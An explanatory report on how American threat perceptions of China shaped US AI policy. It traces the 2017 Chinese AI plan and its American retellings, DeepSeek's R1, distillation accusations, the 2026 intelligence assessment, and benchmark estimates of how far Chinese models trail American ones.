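# How Perceptions of China Shaped American Support for AI Development

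## Background: what the AI race means and who decides

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since about 2017, American officials, companies and commissions have argued that the United States must back the technology because China is catching up or means to dominate it. This argument rests on a threat perception, meaning a government's judgement of what a rival can do and intends to do. The perception usually comes with a race narrative, the claim that the two countries are in a contest over AI that one of them will win. President Donald Trump expressed this narrative in a July 2025 speech when he said "America is going to win it," as Axios reported in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

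Officials who agree with that sentence can still want opposite policies, because they mean different things by winning and by supporting AI.

### What counts as support

Some government support for AI is financial. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in scientific research, as Collins (2025) reported in *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*. Military purchasing also gives AI companies revenue from a reliable customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

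The government can also support AI by removing obstacles. Training and running AI takes so much electricity that a quick data-centre permit or grid connection may be worth more to a company than a grant. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, cited an International Energy Agency estimate in his testimony to Congress, published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). It projects that American data centres will need 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 9% of the country's electricity demand and more than double their 2024 use. Light regulation also removes obstacles, by sparing developers the expense of tests, reports and lawsuits, and it costs the Treasury nothing.

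Other measures slow the rival. The main ones are export controls, which forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Such restrictions cost American chip companies sales, so they count as support only for someone who cares more about the gap between the two countries than about those sales. The race narrative has served all of these causes. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how the industry used the narrative to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation.

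### Capability and intention

*Threat Perception in International Relations* (Miguel, 2013) defines threat perception as one international actor's perception that another actor, or something that actor does, threatens its security. In practice, a government has to estimate both what a rival can do and what it wants to do. The rival's capability includes how good its models are, how many chips it has, and how fast it can build power stations. Analysts can roughly measure much of this, but they must infer the rival's intentions from its plans, speeches and past conduct.

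The Vietnam War shows how misjudging an adversary's intentions can make a policy fail. Throughout the 1960s, as the political scientist Robert Jervis recounted in *Deterrence and Perception*, American officials expected the threat of a long and punishing war to make North Vietnam give up. The presidential adviser Walt Rostow reasoned that its leader, Ho Chi Minh, "has an industrial complex to protect." Officials worked hard to make the threat believable, but the North was willing to fight the war they were threatening. They had misjudged how much it valued reunification, a mistake that better intelligence about its factories would not have corrected.

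A wrong estimate of capability can change policy just as much. On a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House technology official, was asked how far American AI companies were ahead of Chinese ones. He said it depends on whom you ask: "Three months, six months, 18 months." An official who believes the lead is three months may decide that there is no time for safety rules, but the same official would see time to test models before release if the estimate were 18 months.

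One of the two estimates can also be wrong while the other is right. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and want AI mainly as a tool for the rest of the economy. If so, the United States could count Chinese chips accurately and still start a crash programme to beat Beijing to AGI when Beijing is not pursuing it. But his assessment offers little reassurance if he is wrong or if Chinese leaders change their minds.

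Beijing has to make both estimates about Washington as well. Jervis observed that statesmen know how hard it is to read others but generally believe that their own intentions are clear. This belief feeds the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

### Four races under one name

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, American security scholars Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre identify five AI races between the United States and China. One is a race to the bottom on safety, which both sides should want to avoid. The other four are what people in Washington usually mean when they talk about winning.

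In its most dramatic sense, winning the AI race means reaching AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will give "a decisive economic and military advantage." On this view, a lead of a few months could decide the race permanently. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reject this view in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), arguing that AI knowledge leaks too fast. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later.

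How long a lead in AI lasts depends largely on whether AI can improve itself. If it can, and each improvement speeds up the next, a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson concede that this might produce a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. They may be right about the limits, but a government worried about a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on others) cares about what the leader could do before its rivals catch up.

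A second meaning of "AI race" is competition over military AI, which can sift intelligence, find security flaws in an enemy's software, guide drones or shorten the time a commander needs to decide. Having the best model is only part of this competition, because the armed forces must also buy it, trust it and train people to work with it. Scholars mostly don't call the whole contest an arms race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, though they accept that the contest could include an arms race in military applications.

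The third is adoption across the economy to raise productivity in factories, hospitals, laboratories and offices. The fourth is selling the technology that other countries build on. Americans often call what they sell the American technology stack, meaning chips, cloud services, models and software as a single export. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, offered a measure of success that Kahl and Mitre quote: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that’s winning."

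These meanings lead to different policies. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as Kahl and Mitre noted in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Supporters of export controls cite the same race as a reason to keep such chips scarce. People who want the world to run on American hardware tend to favor selling it, while those who fear a Chinese AGI want to know where every chip ends up.

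### Why one country can lead and trail at once

Each contest rewards different strengths. Pursuing AGI requires a lot of compute, the chips and processing time that companies use to train and run AI models, and compute is expensive. Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. That gap is a major reason American companies make the strongest frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

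Spending on data centres does much less to help a country put robots in its factories. That goal requires cheap sensors, motors and batteries, many manufacturers willing to try the robots, and plenty of electricity. China has all of these, and in 2025 it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity. Chan explained on the Brookings podcast that this advantage can build on itself, because robots at work collect data that engineers use to train better robots, which more factories then buy.

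A weakness in one contest can produce a strength in another. Chinese laboratories are short of compute, so they have put great effort into models that need less of it and are therefore cheap to run. Many are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Edelman said American companies had told him privately that they were uneasy about Chinese models but would still use them at 5% of the price. American companies still earn far more from their models, so even within this contest the leader depends on whether one counts users or revenue.

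The military comparison is the least clear. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability, because its government requires civilian and military developers to work together, while the Pentagon buys slowly. Outsiders can read both countries' policies, but they have a much harder time finding out how well the resulting systems work.

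### Who decides in Washington

The president can act fastest, through executive orders that direct federal agencies. A January 2025 order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It gave Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan. The president also deals with Beijing directly. In September 2026, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

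The newest White House body is the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development, and it began by commissioning a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The choice of an intelligence chief as chair suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it depends on the president and on agencies with their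 own legal powers.

The Commerce Department, one of those agencies, administers the chip export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, including Chinese ones. The Pentagon decides what the armed forces buy and how they use it. Its legal name is still the Department of Defense, though "Department of War" has been a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service paper *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That paper covers Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which gave agencies tasks on AI and cybersecurity, some due within 30 days.

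Congress moves more slowly but has powers that no executive order can provide. It appropriates money, writes the statutes that authorize Commerce to control exports, and can pass laws that override state rules on AI (pre-emption). Its hearings also shape how people perceive threats. Chan gave his testimony in April 2026 to a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge."

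### Who decides in Beijing

In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi sets the priorities. The State Council, the country's cabinet, turns them into national programmes, such as the 2017 AI development plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through industry and public services. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body under the State Council, drafts the five-year plans and steers investment towards them. The latest plan includes "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign chip controls, and robotics is one of its main priorities. Foreign observers see the finished documents but little of the debate behind them, so the Chinese government's intentions are harder to judge than those of the US government, whose officials disagree in public.

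### How far companies act on their own

American AI companies raise their own money and choose their own goals. Edelman thought it highly likely that the free cash flow of Nvidia, Apple, Google and perhaps Amazon exceeded what the Chinese state could put into AI. The Trump administration has mostly bargained with AI companies. At the September 2026 launch of an accord with six of them, Vance praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies later promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, though the pledge remains voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

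Chinese companies have more freedom than the phrase "state-led" implies. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk openly about AGI even though it is not the government's goal. But the state steers companies through plans, public investment funds and local governments, and sometimes overrules them. After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chip makers, although Chinese laboratories were short of compute. Washington also limits American companies' decisions about chips, since Nvidia needs government permission to sell its best ones to China.

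### Timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- October 2023: The Biden administration tightens those controls.
- January 2025: Trump signs the order on "global AI dominance"; DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
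- November 2025: Trump signs the order creating the Genesis Mission.
- May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree on an AI safety channel; the White House announces its accord with six companies.
- October 2026: Trump names the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which adopts its charter.
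- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the six companies' safety deadlines.

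## Which events made American officials fear Chinese AI

American alarm about Chinese AI began on 20 July 2017, when China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Over the next nine years, a popular book, a cheap and capable Chinese model, a set of accusations about copying and an annual intelligence report added to the alarm. Some of these were evidence of China's abilities and others of its intentions, and Americans regularly confused the two.

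### The 2017 plan and its readers

Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, translated the State Council's whole AI plan into English within two weeks. The plan called for Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020. By 2025, "some technologies and applications" would reach a world-leading level. By 2030, Chinese AI theory, technology and applications would all reach that level, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center." The State Council also wanted a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, in 2030.

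The meaning of the plan's 2030 goal depends partly on translation. *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017), published by the state-run newspaper China Daily, explained to English readers that China would become "one of the major" AI innovation centres. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either main or major, and Chinese has no word for "the" to make clear which is meant. A country that wants to be one of several centres need not displace any other. But other parts of the plan are clearly ambitious. It called AI "a new focus of international competition," sought a "first-mover advantage" and aimed to use the technology to strengthen national defence.

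The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few top researchers. As evidence of capability, the plan therefore suggested that China was behind.

Americans left out much of this when they retold it. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, summarised the plan at a Washington conference by saying that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, "be better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030 (Schmidt, 2017, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*). The plan contains no promise to be better than the United States by 2025. Schmidt's own forecast, given in answer to a question, was milder. He said the American lead would last about five years, after which the two countries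 might be level.

Press reports exaggerated the story further. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the 2025 date in its headline as Schmidt's prediction, though the article also noted that he disliked the term "arms race." Another report on the speech, the Washington Examiner's *Google*, opened with the words "China's military plans to 'dominate'" the industry, although Schmidt had been describing a civilian government's strategy. A month later, the security analyst Gregory Allen wrote in CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025, five years before the plan's actual date.

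Allen wrote his article partly because some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at the plan. But the worry spread quickly. Transformer reported that the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. By early 2018, a National Security Council memo to Trump about 5G phone networks referred to China winning the "algorithm battles," according to Ding (2018) in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*.

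A more careful reading had been available since 1 August 2017, when the plan's translators published *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). They did not fully agree with one another. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, said the plan was "not a moonshot" because it was a long wish list without one clear objective, and with little about method beyond spending money. He thought some passages existed mainly to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He expected real money to follow, but thought it was a mistake to read the plan as a ploy for world domination when it mostly concerned domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as a fading science ministry's attempt to stay relevant while private companies took the lead.

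Elsa Kania, who wrote the last part, was more worried. She thought the plan's detail and funding gave China a chance of surpassing the United States, and she expected the armed forces to use whatever civilian researchers achieved. Her argument is the better case for alarm because it rests on what the government was preparing to do rather than on misquoted targets. The plan was good evidence that Chinese leaders wanted to be at or near the top in AI, but American retellings presented that target as a forecast of what China would achieve.

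### What people meant by a "Sputnik moment"

Schmidt compared the plan to Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Sputnik shocked Americans partly because a rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a warhead a very long way. Congress created the space agency NASA the following year and spent heavily on science education. A "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's success that shocks a country into action.

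Chinese experts applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to AI before Americans did. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. According to Ding, two professors who advised on the State Council's plan called this a Sputnik moment for Chinese officials. So the plan, which alarmed American officials, was partly a response to AlphaGo's win.

Schmidt used the Sputnik comparison to ask for federal research money, a national AI strategy and easier immigration for foreign computer scientists. He cited NASA and the interstate highways as examples of what such a moment can produce, although Congress had funded the highways in 1956, before Sputnik flew. He did not mind whether the country acted from fear or from a wish to lead: "I don't care how we get there." Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense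 secretary, calling for a response from the highest levels of government. Work was struck by what he called a Chinese estimate that AI could boost growth by 26% by 2030, which matches a forecast by the accounting firm PwC.

Schmidt also stood to gain from the spending he wanted. Fortune (2020) described him and several politicians as apparently stoking fears of China to make AI funding seem urgent, and pointed to his large Alphabet holding and his investments in AI start-ups. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong about research budgets. But the plan China published in 2017 was weaker evidence of technical ability than Sputnik, a working satellite that anyone with a suitable radio could hear.

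### A bestseller and an index

Two assessments of China's strength in AI appeared in 2018. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, gave the bullish one in his book *AI Superpowers*. Lee runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and had money in the companies he praised. He argued that researchers had already made the great discovery of the period, deep learning, and that the advantage would now pass to whoever applied it best. He thought China was well equipped to do so because it had vast amounts of data, fiercely competitive entrepreneurs, plenty of capable engineers and a helpful government. His prediction gave American readers a reason to believe China could meet its 2030 target.

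In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, published a less alarming estimate of China's AI capability. He split AI capability into four drivers and looked for statistics on each country's share of the world total. He averaged the statistics within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
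| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Overall score | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data, so Ding tested the popular argument that data matters most. He found that data would need over four times the weight of each other driver for China to draw level. By his numbers, the break-even point is about 5.2 times.

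Axios reported on Ding's index under the headline *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018). The index measures shares of people, money, phones and factories, not quality, and a country with half as many experts doesn't necessarily build systems that are half as good. Ding called the index a first cut and warned that the exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes.

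The index also barely reflects how fast China was advancing. China received 11.3% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48% in 2017, more than the United States. Ding averaged the 2017 figure with investment totals from 2012 to 2016, when China's share was under 7%. Readers could take comfort from his overall score for China's capabilities but find grounds for concern in the same table about where China was heading. Ding also argued that economic benefit was the immediate reason for China's AI push, and that Beijing might not define winning as Americans did.

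Lee thought an era of applying AI would favour China, but Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told senators that China is "far from being a science and technology superpower" when countries are judged by how well they spread new technology through their economies.

### DeepSeek's R1

By January 2025, the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, had long since warned about China, and the United States had been restricting chip exports to China for more than two years. On 20 January, the day Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

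R1 became a sensation because it was said to have cost about $5.6 million. The number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of processing time on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It stated in the report that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. Commentators who compared $5.6 million with the budgets of American companies were comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of running a laboratory.

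Investors were alarmed anyway, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. The fall wiped out almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss of any American company up to then. Their fear was commercial, because Nvidia might sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer. Trump called R1's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Transformer reported that David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had rescinded it on the day R1 came out, so the model is very unlikely to have been his reason.

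Just Security, a law and policy publication, recalled that people also widely revived the Sputnik comparison for R1. It fitted better than in 2017 because there was now a working product to examine. In a commentary translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, a Chinese writer said that few people abroad had thought China could compete before DeepSeek, but that afterwards Americans had to face China's strength.

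Within days, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, offered a calmer interpretation, writing that V3 was roughly what he had expected given the steadily falling cost of training. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, later judged that people had overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but also that the shock showed how complacent Americans had become. Both judgements could be right, because even a model that fit the trend could surprise people who hadn't been following it.

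Of all these events, R1 gave the clearest evidence of Chinese capability, because outsiders could run the model and test it. It showed that a Chinese laboratory could reproduce an American advance within months, despite restrictions on the chips it could buy. It was much weaker evidence of what Xi's government wanted from AI, because a private company funded by a hedge fund had built the model and released it for free.

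### The distillation accusations

A year later American companies gave distillation as another explanation for some of China's progress. In distillation, a laboratory sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers to copy some of the stronger model's abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to do this systematically, according to Just Security.

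On 23 February, Anthropic made its own accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. DeepSeek was the best known of the three in Washington, but MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It linked another campaign to Moonshot by matching request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

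These claims are specific, but they rest on Anthropic's own records and investigation. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

Americans disagreed about what kind of offence this was. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to the false accounts and the copying without permission. Arbel and Tokson listed the episode among the ordinary ways AI knowledge spreads, alongside published papers and open releases. The language in Congress was harsher. Anthropic had accused three companies, but the House committee named China itself as the thief in the title of its April hearing.

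Just Security concluded that engineering alone did not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. That seems fair, but the number of exchanges with Claude does not measure how much of R1's performance came from copying. Chan told the committee that the campaigns were serious and that companies should prevent them, but that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to Chinese laboratories' published research, which American researchers recognise as innovative.

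The accusations are therefore mixed evidence about Chinese capability. Laboratories don't go to this trouble to copy models worse than their own, so the campaigns suggest that the Chinese companies were behind, but also that a follower can partly catch up cheaply. The accusations are also evidence that the companies were willing to break a competitor's rules. Connecting the campaigns with the aims of the Chinese state would require showing that officials ordered or encouraged the copying.

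### The 2026 threat assessment

In its March 2026 annual assessment of threats to the United States, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030."

For the first, the agencies cited China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, which they said were helping it spread AI at scale. Ding had counted most of these kinds of inputs eight years earlier. The public text describes the United States as the leader but doesn't estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones.

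The agencies gave no source for the second statement. The date matches the 2017 plan, but that plan's 2030 target was for China to become the world's primary AI innovation centre, and it does not mention displacing the United States. In the 2025 edition, which Dawn quoted, the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power." In 2026 they dropped "almost certainly" and stated the claim as fact. They may have secret evidence that justifies the change, but readers of the public version cannot tell.

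Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to senators on 18 March. Her prepared remarks, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), included the claim that China aims to displace the United States. According to the transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she called China the most capable competitor in AI but left out that claim. She shortened other passages too, so perhaps she was only saving time.

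Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was much more prominent in the new intelligence report than in the previous two editions, while earlier concerns about disinformation were largely gone. It also attributed an AI-assisted extortion operation to China. Gabbard mentioned the operation in her opening statement, but neither version of the statement names a country.

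The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) accused the intelligence agencies of underestimating America's adversaries, especially over cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. On AI, the agencies wrote that the American lead is "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own." If they are right, some of the Chinese effort that worries Washington is a response to the American lead.

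## How close China is and whether it is racing

The American intelligence agencies published no estimate in March 2026 of how far China was behind in AI, and Trump and his cabinet have been vague. In clips that Brookings played on its June 2026 podcast, Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially." Several testers' estimates of the gap for 2026 range from about three months to about eight, and much of the difference comes from what they tested and when.

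### How far behind Chinese models are

The newest estimate of general ability, rather than of a single skill such as hacking, dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, whose trained parameters are not public. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because the scores stay comparable over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

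The 93-day lag depends partly on when it was measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. When their weights were published, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so the best Chinese open models have been following their American equivalents more quickly. Raschka's method leaves out Chinese models that are not open-weight, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

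Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of skills such as office work, programming and answering hard academic questions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model's score as 55. On the day Moonshot launched it, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). An official who checked the index in late October and again in early December would have seen a near tie become a clear American lead.

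The research group Epoch AI has a longer record in its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. As of about the end of 2025, every leading model on the index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. That estimate does not compare Chinese models with American ones, but Chinese companies made most of the strongest open models in the data.

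Epoch's margins of error are wide. It gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from about 148 to 159. The bottom of that range is slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The top is level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The data are therefore consistent with a lag of anywhere from almost zero to about eight months.

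### Why the estimates disagree

The US government's estimate is at the high end. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate an ability score θ for each model and a difficulty score δ for each task. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), then rescaled the scores so that each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task where DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance.

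DeepSeek's own tests gave a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks it looked like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's results show where the two sets part ways:

| Test | What it contains | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Public science questions | 96% | 90% |
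| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Public competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public software repairs | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Unpublished programming tasks | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Unpublished abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a company can also deliberately train on similar ones. Both are much harder with questions that few people have seen. The public tests in mathematics and science also can't fully show how much better GPT-5.5 is, because it gets nearly everything right. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern more generally, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

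CAISI's neutrality could be questioned because it belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China. But it committed to its set of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Moonshot's results show the same effect of choosing one's own tests. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A week later, the American and British governments published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in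 cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The test included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

A model that scores far below its rivals may be only a few months behind them. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). American models had improved unusually fast at hacking that spring, so a lag of a few months left Kimi K3 many points behind. On 8 December AISI judged that the gap was broadly unchanged, after finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic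 model from June.

Old tests can also make a follower look closer than it is. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* scored models against the best of their own period and found that DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 to 95.5. But by then OpenAI had released a newer model, o1. Distillation may have a similar effect. Training a model on Claude's answers exposes it to good responses to common kinds of questions, which probably helps it more on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work.

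All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can use. Raschka warned that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch's data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system that the company had not released. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the American lead is longer than public models suggest.

None of these testers ranked a Chinese model first overall, so the American lead is a firm finding, but its length is much less certain. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) said Stanford University's latest AI Index had found that the gap had largely closed. That claim fits the scores on many public tests but is a poor description of the results on CAISI's unpublished tasks.

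### Chips, money, electricity and robots

China has come this close with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 86 times as much, though it labels both American figures speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. Later developers can often reach the same level of performance with less compute, but they also need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

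China's supply of chips is growing from a weak position. In his April 2026 testimony to Congress, Chan said that Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. Each of these chips is much less powerful than Nvidia's best, so the totals make China's supply look stronger than it is. Huawei compensates by connecting many chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

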